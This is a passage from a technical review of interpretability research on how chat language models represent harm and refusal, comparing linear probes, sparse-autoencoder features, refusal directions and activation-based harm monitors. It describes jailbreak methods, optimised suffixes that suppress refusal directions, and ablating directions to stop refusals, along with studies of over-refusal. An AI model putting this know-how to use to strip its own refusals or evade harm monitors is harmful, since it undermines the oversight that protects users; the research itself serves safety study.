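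An AUC near 1 also doesn't show how well a probe would work in practice, where nearly all requests are harmless and false alarms are a serious problem. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about bioweapons. Because they consider the ordinary AUC unreliable for this purpose, they measured the share of harmful prompts caught at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives the lowest rates as much weight as the higher ones. Their best linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. A probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier they tried, because a short dangerous passage barely changes the average over a long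 text.

Dense probes are thus a strong baseline that needs little compute, but they are not perfect. At low false positive rates, a sparse feature can do better than its AUC suggests, like the earlier feature with an AUC of 0.80 that is never active on harmless requests.

### Single neurons and feature counts

A single neuron in the model itself can come close to a dedicated safety classifier. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report that one MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC comparable to that of Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, a benchmark of harmful requests and safe ones that look harmful. They found the neuron by using labelled requests to search the model for neurons linked to refusal. An SAE, by contrast, learns its features without labels and from the residual stream, where many neurons' contributions have already been added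 together.

Choosing the best SAE feature also requires labels, so the difference comes from the candidates as much as from the selection. The neuron shows that the model can concentrate much of the information about harm in one number. An SAE may not have a feature for that number, though, because it is trained to reconstruct the whole activation, not to preserve the neurons that contributed to it.

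There appears to be no published count of how many SAE features exceed a given AUC on harmful or refused requests, nor a random control for such a count. Smith and colleagues concentrate on the best feature and on small groups. Their training set would be large enough, with a standard error of about 0.009, to rule out features passing a threshold by chance. It would not rule out random directions passing because the two classes lie far apart, and the dense AUC of 1.0 makes that possibility hard to dismiss. At least one feature of a finetuned SAE must have scored well above 0.8 on the OOD requests, because the best one came close to the dense probe in some cases, but the DeepMind results don't show whether there was one such feature or hundreds.

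## Detecting harm and detecting refusal are different tests

The DeepMind test labels a successful jailbreak as harmful, whereas a refusal test would label it as answered. A feature that tracks the model's refusals exactly would get successful jailbreaks wrong on the first test but not the second, so whether a feature "recovers refusal" depends on which label the test uses.

### Four kinds of request

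A request is harmful or harmless, and the model refuses or answers it, which gives four kinds of request.

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Plainly harmful requests, as in AdvBench and HarmBench | Successful jailbreaks |
| Harmless | Requests that only sound dangerous, such as "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination" | Everyday instructions, as in Alpaca |

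The request about procrastination is a real case from *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), which reports that Qwen3-8B declined it before offering a plan to overcome procrastination.

Most datasets fill only two of the four combinations of harm and refusal, because chat models refuse nearly every plain AdvBench request and answer nearly every Alpaca instruction. The harm and refusal labels are then almost identical, so any score has almost the same AUC for both. With 100 requests in each of these two combinations, a perfect harm detector and a perfect refusal detector both have an AUC of 1.0 on either label. With 100 requests in each of the four, the harm detector has an AUC of 1.0 for harm but 0.5 for refusal, and the refusal detector has the reverse. If a researcher adds only 100 jailbreaks, which are harmful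 requests that the model answers, to the original two combinations, each detector has an AUC of 0.75 on the other label.

A detector can also score well by picking up on topic or phrasing. Mishra and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts alone. On held-out requests from the same sources as the training data, it had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with at least 0.998 for monitors that read activations. A sparse feature with an AUC of 0.95 on such data could be tracking harm, the coming refusal, a topic or a style of writing.

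### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Two less common cases can separate the harm signal from the refusal signal: harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of such requests with the clusters formed by typical harmful and harmless requests. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model refused.

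The order of computation makes this plausible. The last instruction token is the first point where the model has processed the whole request. The model computes the first word of its reply from the last template token, so the decision to refuse must be readable there by the final layer.

Arditi and colleagues took r from the template tokens and selected it by its effect on refusal, so it is probably closer to Zhao's refusal signal than to the harm signal.

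Mishra and colleagues tested the separation between harm and refusal on 15 chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. Their 1,048 requests covered all four combinations of harmful or harmless and refused or not refused. Each model refused between 198 and 340 of the 410 harmful requests and between 23 and 123 of the 638 harmless ones.

Even with such data, a pure harm score can predict refusals, because requests that look more harmful are more likely to make any model refuse. The researchers therefore looked at requests on which two models, A and B, disagree. Let π(A) be the AUC with which A's score ranks the requests A refused above those it answered, and π(B) the same for B. They computed

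Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If both scores measured only how harmful a request looks, they would rank the requests identically. On these requests, B refuses exactly what A answers, so a π(A) of 0.7 would then mean a π(B) of 0.3, and Π would be 0. A positive Π means the scores follow each model's own decisions.

They applied this test to Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao and colleagues designed to catch harmful requests even when the model complies. Latent Guard measures whether an activation is closer to the average harmful or the average harmless one, and averages the result over all layers. Its Π was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. The model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal word had a Π of 0.45.

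Within the harmful requests alone, with the refused ones as positives, the AUC was 0.71 at the instruction token and 0.90 at the template token. When the comparison was limited to requests that equally many other models refused, the values fell to 0.59 and 0.76. The instruction token thus carries mostly the model's judgment of the request and a little information about its decision whether to refuse, while the template token carries much more information about that decision.

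The result also depends on the layer. On a separate set of reworded requests, early-layer activations at the template token were as independent of the decision to refuse as those at the instruction token. Activations at the template token became linked to the decision about 40 to 50% of the way through the network. Testing features on the same harm-labelled requests can therefore favour harm features at one layer or token and refusal features at another.

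### Harm features and refusal features

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* looks for the same separation among SAE features. It applies public residual-stream SAEs, trained on the base models, to the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers chose features in three steps.

1. They computed r and kept, at every layer, the ten features whose decoder vectors had the highest cosine with it.
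2. They estimated how much each of these features affects the start of the reply. Refusals usually begin with "I", as in "I cannot", so they used m, the probability of the first word that the model produces when r is removed, minus the probability of "I".
3. They ranked the features by this estimate, averaged over all tokens, and kept the top 20.

The estimate in the second step avoids a separate experiment for every feature. It multiplies the sensitivity of m to the feature by the change in the feature's activation when r is removed:

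effect of feature i ≈ (∂m/∂fᵢ) × (fᵢ without r − fᵢ with r)

The estimate averages the sensitivity over ten points between the two states. Selecting by this estimate alone, without the first step, gave irrelevant features in Gemma, such as those for creativity or programming syntax.

To separate harm features from refusal features, they repeated the selection for seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm. They labelled a feature a refusal feature if it appeared in all seven lists, and a harm feature if it appeared in only some. Gemma had seven refusal features and Llama had ten. They reasoned that a feature for violence should matter only for some categories, while features involved in refusal should matter for all of them.

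This rule would mislabel a feature for harm in general as a refusal feature, because that feature would also appear in all seven lists. Descriptions written by language models offer some reassurance, since they indicate that several refusal features respond to text about caution or the need for approval. But the researchers do not trust such descriptions without causal evidence.

One experiment tested whether the harm features drive the refusal features by multiplying the harm features' activations by −3 and measuring the refusal features on the template tokens. The suppression rate is the share of the refusal features' activation that disappears.

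| | Suppression, harm features changed | Suppression, random features changed | Drop in probability of "I", harm features changed | Drop in probability of "I", random features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The random set was 100 times as large as the harm set, so it was a demanding control. The harm features clearly influence the refusal features, but they do not necessarily supply half of the refusal features' activation, because multiplying an activation by −3 changes it four times as much as switching it off. If the refusal features responded in proportion, switching off the harm features would suppress them by only about 0.12 or 0.13.

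Jailbreaks give better evidence that the two sets differ. The researchers took harmful requests from WildJailbreak that had been rewritten to look innocent, had GPT-4o turn them back into openly harmful ones, and kept the pairs in which the model refused the open version. When the disguise had worked, the refusal features were weaker on the disguised version than on the open one, by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama. When the disguise had failed, they were only 18% and 10% weaker.

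The harm features, selected separately for each request here, changed less when a jailbreak worked, by 49% in Gemma and 10% in Llama. The Llama result fits a model that still detects the harm but answers anyway. In Gemma, successful jailbreaks also hid much of the harm from the features meant to detect it, so harm detection and refusal are less clearly separated.

### Why the refusal features beat the dense probe

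The same paper reports the result favouring sparse features that seemed to contradict DeepMind's. The researchers trained two linear probes on plain harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak, one on the full activation and one on the seven or ten refusal features. They tested both on new plain harmful requests and on harmful jailbreaks that the model had answered. They counted a label as correct if it was "harmful" for a plain request or "harmless" for an answered jailbreak.

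| Model and probe | Plain requests labelled harmful | Answered jailbreaks labelled harmless | Average | Share of all test requests labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, dense | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gemma, refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Llama, dense | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Llama, refusal features | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The last column is calculated from the two columns before the average. Every request in this test is harmful, so the column gives the score each probe would have had under the harm label. The order reverses under that label, and the dense probe scores higher than the refusal features in both Gemma (0.67 to 0.52) and Llama (0.97 to 0.59).

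*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the dense probe as overfitting to the harmful label, but in Llama the probe's supposed failure is that it still classifies harmful requests as harmful when the model does not refuse them. The refusal features succeed because they are inactive in those cases. That helps them predict refusal, but it makes them dangerous as harm detectors because they would miss harmful requests that the model answers.

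The test also does not show that the dense probe detects harm well. The test data contained no harmless requests, so a probe that labels everything harmful would score 1.0 in the last column. A random baseline in Llama scored 0.99. The dense probe was also unreliable in Gemma, where it missed about half of the answered jailbreaks.

The scores appear to be accuracies, which depend on the cut-off. Suppose the dense probe outputs 9 for plain harmful requests, 6 for answered jailbreaks and 1 for harmless requests, with a cut-off at 5. It would label both kinds of harmful request as harmful and so average 0.5 in this test. But it would also rank every refused request above every answered one, which is an AUC of 1.0 for refusal. We cannot tell from accuracies alone whether the dense probe lacked information about refusal or had its cut-off in the wrong place for detecting refusal.

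Both probes learned from harm labels, but the sparse probe also had an advantage because the researchers had selected its features for their effect on refusal. Training the dense probe on refused and answered requests would have made the comparison fairer. The plain requests and the jailbreaks also differ in style, so a feature that responds to blunt wording could do well without tracking whether the model refuses. Comparing successful and failed jailbreaks would avoid this problem.

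The difference in labels explains most of the conflict with the DeepMind result on harmful intent, where the dense probe won. The two studies also used different models, SAEs, data and feature selection, so they aren't a controlled comparison. DeepMind's training data already contained some jailbreaks, and its test included harmless tasks with dangerous text. DeepMind selected features at one layer by how well they separated harmful from harmless requests, while the refusal study chose features from many layers by a causal criterion. Nobody appears to have scored one set of features under both labels on the same requests. Neither result supports using only one feature, since the successful sparse probe used seven or ten.

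### Monitors compared with the model's own refusals

If the harm signal is still present when the model fails to refuse, a monitor that reads it should catch requests that the model wrongly answers. Mishra and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 38 classifiers, which they call "readers", that each use activations at one of the two tokens. These included versions of Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and several refusal directions.

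The test used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, reworded so that their surface features suggested the wrong class. Some harmful requests had misspellings, slang or a persuasive justification, and some harmless requests contained violent words. The researchers treated the model's own refusal as a competing detector. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless requests and 32% of the harmful ones. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused, and then counted the harmful requests that the monitor flagged.

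| Detector | Harmful requests caught (median over 15 models) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 23% |
| Linear probe, last instruction token | 31% |
| Classifier on word counts | 24% |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |
| Latent Guard, last template token | 44% |

Latent Guard used about 100 training examples per class here, while the linear probe and the two text classifiers used 2,000. One text classifier used word counts, and the other used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small model produces to summarise a text. Neither had access to the chat model.

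The instruction-token monitors, which are largely independent of the model's decision, caught no more harmful requests than the model refused. At the template token, Latent Guard caught more harmful requests than the model refused for 12 models, and it did not catch fewer for any model. The typical gain within a model was 7.4 percentage points, which is smaller than the gap between the two medians.

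This gain seems to come from measuring the decision in finer detail than a yes-or-no refusal allows. Latent Guard at the template token performed almost identically to a refusal direction of the kind Arditi and colleagues use. More training on harm labels also made template-token probes worse. With 100 examples per class, a linear probe caught 8.2 percentage points more than the refusals did, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer. Over the same range, its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12, so the probe lost its advantage as it tracked the decision less closely. Across all 38 readers, those with a Π of at least 0.25 beat the refusals by 4 to 10 points, while those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3.

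Part of the gain also comes from errors in the refusal label. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this rule had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were sanitised answers or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. The group of harmful requests labelled as answered can therefore include many near-refusals, which makes a refusal feature look better at detecting harm than it is.

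The one exception came when the researchers set the thresholds using only the harmless requests with violent words. Instruction-token probes trained on 2,000 examples per class then caught about 47 to 49 percentage points more harmful requests than the refusals did. Text classifiers trained on the same examples did not show this gain. But at that threshold, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrappers, compared with 4% for the refusals.

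Mishra and colleagues conclude that monitors that track harm itself work no better than the model's own behaviour, and that the better monitors cannot check that behaviour independently. This conclusion covers monitors that read a single token in open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and none of the 38 monitors used SAE features. If a sparse feature read at the template token outperforms the model's refusals, it too could be detecting either harm or a near-refusal.

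### Recognising harm and writing refusal

The two signals also differ in which parts of the network produce them. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 base models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, with their chat-trained versions. It examines the separate updates that attention and the MLP add to the residual stream at each layer.

They measured recognition of harm by the AUC of a linear probe on each update. For refusal, they translated the residual stream h directly into scores z for possible next words, as if the network ended at that layer, and computed

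R(h) = log Σ exp(z of refusal words) − log Σ exp(z of compliance words)

The amount by which an update u "writes" refusal is R(h + u) − R(h). The researchers averaged this difference over harmful requests and subtracted its average over harmless ones, so an update that favours refusal equally for every request scores zero.

Attention updates had a higher average AUC for harm than MLP updates in all 36 models, with the largest difference in early layers. Chat training did not systematically raise these AUCs, but it increased the MLPs' refusal writing in all 18 pairs. The median share of this writing in the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. Translating early layers into words is unreliable, which could exaggerate the role of late layers, but the researchers used the same method before and after training, so this unreliability is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

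A probe can detect harm in a base model before chat training has taught the model to refuse. A high AUC for detecting harm is therefore weak evidence that a feature is related to refusal. Running the same test on the base model would show how much of that AUC was present before chat training.

In six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the answer, a probe could detect harm throughout the reasoning, but the models wrote a strong refusal signal only at the start of the answer. This fits the finding that the decision whether to refuse is easiest to read just before the reply.

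Weng and colleagues then scored requests from the rarer cells on both measures. Jailbreaks made with ReNeLLM had weak recognition and weak refusal writing. Those made with PAIR and AutoDAN also had weak refusal writing but kept more of the recognition, so a harm detector would have a better chance of catching them. A refusal detector would tend to miss jailbreaks from all three methods. Among the safe requests in XSTest, the ones the models refused had higher recognition scores than the ones they answered, but lower scores than AdvBench requests. Over-refusal therefore starts partly in the harm signal, so even data from all four cells will not make the two signals fully independent.

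The two measures still provide different information. The researchers trained a classifier to predict which of the four cells a request belongs to, and used it to choose a safety reminder, a helpfulness reminder, both or neither. The average error rate across successful jailbreaks, false refusals of ordinary requests and false refusals of alarming ones was 38.1% with recognition alone, 35.0% with refusal writing alone and 30.3% with both.

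### Danger or wording

Even with examples in all four cells, a detector may still rely on wording. XSTest is a useful check because its safe requests also sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports that a probe with an AUC of at least 0.990 at separating AdvBench from Alpaca had an AUC of only 0.79 at separating unsafe from safe XSTest requests.

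Wording may not explain all of the drop, because a classifier can also do worse on a new source whose requests are subtler. But 0.79 is well above chance, so the probe does not respond to alarming words alone. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Kwon also compared AdvBench requests with and without such words. The average probe score was 0.98 in both groups, and the model refused all of the requests. The model also refused 59% of the safe XSTest requests, although their average probe score was only 0.23, so refusal and the harm score clearly diverged on these requests.

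Some people in forum discussions have made the stronger claim that the refusal direction tracks grammar rather than danger. Their evidence comes from a direction computed from pairs of phrases that open refusals and acceptances, such as "I can't" and "Of course". Turning an instruction into a statement moves a text much further along that direction than replacing a dangerous subject with a safe one.

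This direction comes from comparing two ways to begin a reply, whereas r comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests. Harm can also affect a score that depends strongly on grammar. Suppose that harm raises a score by 3 standard deviations and phrasing the text as an instruction raises it by 8. If all requests are instructions, the AUC for harm is 0.98, because grammar doesn't vary. If half the requests in each class are statements, harmless instructions score above nearly all harmful statements, and the AUC falls to 0.74. A dense probe could restore it by subtracting the effect of grammar, as in the earlier example with request length, but a single sparse feature could not.

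The claim is more convincing as a warning about data. DeepMind's early feature for question marks had a high AUC for this reason, and Kwon's comparison within AdvBench cannot rule out grammar as a cue because its requests are nearly all instructions. A better test would vary harm and grammar separately, with harmful and harmless versions of both instructions and statements, and record whether the model refuses each one.

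## Rebuilding the refusal direction from dictionary vectors

The geometric claim is that one decoder vector, or a sum of a few, should reproduce the refusal direction r. Whether this holds depends on how one compares r with a dictionary, on the text used to train the SAE, and on whether the model has a single refusal direction.

### Three ways to compare r with a dictionary

The simplest method ranks features by the cosine between the refusal direction r and each decoder vector. Among 16,384 random vectors with 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, the highest cosine with r would be about 0.08, so a cosine of 0.3 is very unlikely to occur by chance. But a feature with a cosine of 0.3 can account for only 9% of r's squared length, since that share is the square of the cosine.

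The second method runs the requests through the SAE. Every activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its residual error, so subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives

r = Σᵢ Δᵢ dᵢ + (mean error on harmful requests − mean error on harmless requests)

Here Δᵢ is feature i's mean activation on harmful requests minus its mean activation on harmless ones. If all decoder vectors have length 1, the size of Δᵢ measures how much the feature contributes to r. The error term is the part of r that the SAE leaves out.

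Feeding r into the encoder would be quicker, but the result can be meaningless. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B with a difference vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The strongest feature had an activation of 95.0 on the vector and 89.1 on a vector of zeros, and the second strongest had 36.3 and 35.9. The encoder's learned offsets produced nearly all of these activations, because a difference between two averages is much shorter than a normal activation. Making the vector longer did not help, because the offsets cancel components that all activations share, and the subtraction has already removed those.

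An encoder also cannot return negative values. In the same experiment, 51.2% of the features active on either kind of prompt were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. These features should have negative coefficients in the difference vector, but the encoder can only set them to zero. In place of one such feature, the encoder activated another that pointed in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.82) and was rarely active on the prompts themselves. Both problems should affect r too, because it is also a difference in means. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the prompts before subtracting, as in the formula above.

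The third method, sparse regression, ignores the encoder. It looks for k decoder vectors and weights wᵢ that minimise

‖r − Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ‖² / ‖r‖²

This relative error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 if the reconstruction is no better than a vector of zeros. Trying every set of k features is impractical in a large dictionary, so a search usually adds one feature at a time, choosing the one closest to the part of r not yet reconstructed.

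The three methods can give different results even with a tiny dictionary. Suppose r = A + B, where A and B are perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1. A third decoder vector, C, has a cosine of 0.8 with r, but the rest of C points in an unrelated direction, and C's feature is never active on the requests.

| Feature | Cosine with r | Difference in mean activation | Weight in the best two-feature regression |
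|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

C ranks first by cosine and last by the other two methods. A search that adds one feature at a time would also start with C. Its best two-feature fit would then have a relative error of 0.26, whereas A and B together have an error of 0.

### When the best match is only a part

Suppose r is the sum of four perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1, r = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄. Its length is 2, and its cosine with each of the four is 0.5.

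| Number of features | Best cosine with r | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 |

No single feature recovers r here, yet the dictionary contains it completely. Someone who looked only at the best cosine would miss that.

The same r can also come from very different activations. If every harmful request activates all four features at strength 1 and harmless requests activate none, each feature has an AUC of 1.0. If the harmful requests are instead split equally among weapons, fraud, drugs and hacking, and each topic activates only its own feature at strength 4, the averages are the same. But each feature's AUC falls to 0.625, and no individual request moves the activation along r. Rebuilding r therefore does not show how the model represents any one request, because a difference in means can be a sum of features that never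 occur together.

### Training data and missing refusal features

An SAE may lack a good match for r because its training data contained too few harmful requests. In 2024, researchers tested this on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat by training two SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the network. They trained one on the Pile, a large general text collection, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and used 400 million training tokens, identical training settings, and data in the model's chat format.

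The researchers computed r from last-token activations, then recomputed it from each SAE's reconstructions of those activations. The chat SAE's version had a much higher cosine with r and a smaller relative error than the general SAE's, even though the chat SAE used fewer active features per token on chat data (57 compared with 75). The difference looked modest on the usual measure, variance explained, which was 81% for the chat SAE and 75% for the general SAE on chat data.

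They also measured how the error fell as they used more features. For each SAE, they ranked the features by the absolute size of Δᵢ, took the top k, and fitted new weights to r by regression. One feature from the chat SAE rebuilt r better than 32 features from the general SAE. Part of this gap could come from the ranking, since a search of the whole dictionary might have found a better set of 32. But the highest cosine similarity between r and any single feature, which doesn't depend on the ranking, was also much higher in the chat SAE.

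The features with the largest Δᵢ differed in kind as well.

| SAE | Feature | Δᵢ | Where it is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 25840 | 1.55 | Template tokens after a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| Chat | 16770 | 0.92 | The same tokens, often after sexual requests |
| Chat | 11816 | −0.79 | Template tokens after a harmless request |
| General | 9542 | 1.18 | Template tokens, often at the end of a reply |
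| General | 26531 | 0.99 | Line breaks and template tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| General | 12276 | −0.84 | Template tokens after a harmless request |

The general SAE's closest match to r by cosine was another feature, 25271, which tended to respond to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they occurred. The researchers suspect that general text contains plenty of writing about harm but few harmful instructions to a chatbot, so an SAE trained on it gains little from a feature for such instructions. Removing the decoder vector of the chat SAE's best match from the model suppressed refusals slightly more than removing r did. Removing that of the general SAE's best match was less effective.

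To separate the effect of the training text from that of the model, the researchers trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen, one on each dataset. The text mattered more than the model version. The base-model SAE trained on chat text rebuilt r better than the chat-model SAE trained on general text, even though r came from the chat model.

Each combination of model and text had only one SAE, so differences between random seeds could have affected the result. Chat text had the same advantage in both versions of the model, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The result comes from one small model and one SAE design, but it agrees with the DeepMind test on the much larger Gemma 2 9B IT, where finetuning on chats also helped. A low best cosine in a general-purpose SAE may therefore result from its training data and be only weak evidence that the model lacks a compact refusal feature.

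### Two features in Phi-3 Mini

The forum post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports a reconstruction from only two features in Phi-3 Mini, a chat model with 3.8 billion parameters. The post derives a refusal vector from model weights instead of computing r from harmful and harmless requests. It compares the model's first MLP weight matrices with those of a publicly available copy edited to stop it refusing, then applies a singular value decomposition, which lists the main directions of a matrix in order of size. The post uses the second direction as the refusal vector because the first had no effect on refusal and was probably a rounding error.

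Gradient pursuit, a form of sparse regression, rebuilt the refusal direction from two features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 16. One of them, feature 5382, seems to respond to apologies. Removing the reconstruction suppressed refusals better than removing the original vector, and it did not lower the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The paper expresses doubt that the result is robust. The vector came from edited weights and may not be the best refusal vector to rebuild. Using either more or fewer features made performance worse, and the safety scores come from one automatic judge and 100 samples. Because the reconstruction works better than the original vector, it can't be an exact copy. Its success shows that the two features are involved in refusal.

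The agreement between methods is more convincing. Encoding harmful and harmless prompts with the SAE and subtracting the averages also gave the largest differences for the same two features, and this check did not use the edited weights. A second regression algorithm, FISTA, chose these two features as well, but it had the same vector as its input. The method does not succeed with every vector. In two Gemma models, a search found no small set of features that reproduced the effect of a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

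The Phi-3 result required a combination of features, while one feature in the Qwen experiment suppressed refusals about as well as r. The two studies used different models, SAEs and refusal vectors, so we can't tell from them what caused this difference.

### Many directions can control refusal

All these methods take r as the target. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* instead searches for refusal directions by optimisation. The search starts from a random vector and adjusts it to meet three conditions as closely as possible: removing the vector should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave replies to harmless requests unchanged.

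The same procedure can search for a whole cone of directions. A cone of dimension N consists of all sums

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N

where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and no weight λ is negative. The researchers drew 256 directions from each cone and tested what happened when they removed them. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and this happened faster in smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, performance dropped significantly beyond four dimensions.

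If a cone of directions controls refusal, a decoder vector can control refusal even when its cosine with r is low. In a four-dimensional cone with perpendicular edges, a decoder vector along an edge has a cosine of 0.5 with r if r lies in the middle of the cone. If r lies along a different edge, the cosine is 0. The decoder vector controls refusal in both cases.

Two refusal directions can be perpendicular without being separate mechanisms. The researchers found a refusal direction perpendicular to r, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers, presumably because the model computes part of one from the other. They therefore defined a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that removing one direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this test. Each new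 one was less effective than the last, though still better than a random vector. In Gemma-2-2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing r. Combining difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no improvement, so the independent directions seem to add something that r lacks.

However, all the directions had the same target replies, which the researchers generated by removing or adding r, so other targets might produce different directions. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) had to switch off reasoning in the Qwen3 models to repeat the procedure, because the models otherwise begin their replies with "Okay" instead of a word that signals refusal or compliance.

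Optimisation may also find directions that affect the model when manipulated but along which activations hardly vary on ordinary text. The researchers tested one independent direction by searching for suffixes that suppress it. The suffixes they found suppressed the direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so text can change activations along it. But these suffixes were also found by optimisation, so they don't show that ordinary text has the same effect. An SAE learns from the variation in its training activations and is unlikely to learn a direction along which they rarely vary, so a poor match with such a direction would be weak evidence about the SAE's quality.

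### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for instance because they are incomplete or need abilities the model lacks. Joad and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, crime, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests and questions that treat the model as a person. They used 32 prompts of each kind per direction. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between directions for different categories were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions from separate samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99, so small samples do not explain the differences between categories.

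The size of these cosines is harder to interpret because ten of the 11 directions share the same pool of harmless prompts. If the centres of two refusal categories and the centre of the harmless pool are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions from the harmless centre are 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5. Cosines around 0.5 can therefore arise even if two categories have nothing in common except their distance from the harmless prompts.

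Interventions provide better evidence of a common mechanism. Adding any of the 11 directions at the chosen strength made Gemma refuse nearly every request, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. In Gemma, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals about the model's limitations, and the direction for incomplete requests mostly produced complaints that the request was unclear. The styles were less distinct in the Llama and Qwen models.

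Removing the directions gave a different result. Joad and colleagues pooled harmful or otherwise unsuitable requests from all categories and counted how many refusals disappeared.

| Direction removed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category's direction (range over 11) | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| Direction from a mixture of all categories | 81% | 70% | 87% |

A direction from one category usually did poorly at stopping refusals in general, while the mixed direction worked well in all three models. The paper also says that removing a safety direction made refusals of unsafe requests collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, where its main safety direction stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals.

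For the SAE analysis, Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on harmless ones that the model answered. This difference is p − q in the earlier notation, so ranking by on-off AUC would give the same order. They then summed the decoder vectors of the top-ranked features, weighted by their activations on each prompt. The average cosine between this sum and the category's direction was between 0.85 and 0.97. A small group of features can therefore approximate a refusal direction, but the combination may differ between categories. For example, two category directions with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart. If each reconstruction has a cosine of 0.92 with its own direction, or an angle of 23 degrees, the two reconstructions must be at least 14 degrees apart.

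Joad and colleagues conclude that all categories share a core of refusal features and that each adds features for its own topic or style. They took the top 1,000 of 16,384 features for each category and found 878 to 893 on all 11 lists, depending on the layer. These counts probably overstate the core. The analysis looks only at one template token just before the reply, and a comparable SAE has about 91 active features per token. If fewer than 1,000 features are more active on refusals at that token, features that are never active could fill the rest of each list, and breaking ties in a fixed order would put the same ones on every list. The overlap among the top ten features, the only ones used in the steering experiments, would be more informative.

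The description of a shared feature also depends on the examples used to label it. Given examples from all datasets, a language model labelled feature 550 as commissioned harmful messages. Given only requests beyond a model's abilities, it labelled the same feature as unsupported types of input. A feature that appears on two lists may therefore respond to different things in each category.

### Two rankings of the same features

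*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* studies harmful requests and requests for the model's own instructions, such as its system prompt, in the same Gemma model. It uses linear support vector machines to separate each kind of request from ordinary factual questions at layer 20. The two resulting directions are about 75 degrees apart (cosine 0.25). The direction r, which comes from the same harmful and ordinary prompts, has a cosine of 0.68 with the direction for harmful requests and 0.24 with the direction for requests about instructions.

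The paper interprets r as a mixture of components for different categories. But r and the classifier direction for harmful requests are 47 degrees apart even though both were computed from the same prompts, so the choice of method alone can produce such angles. The classifier directions are also poorly determined because each category has only ten training prompts.

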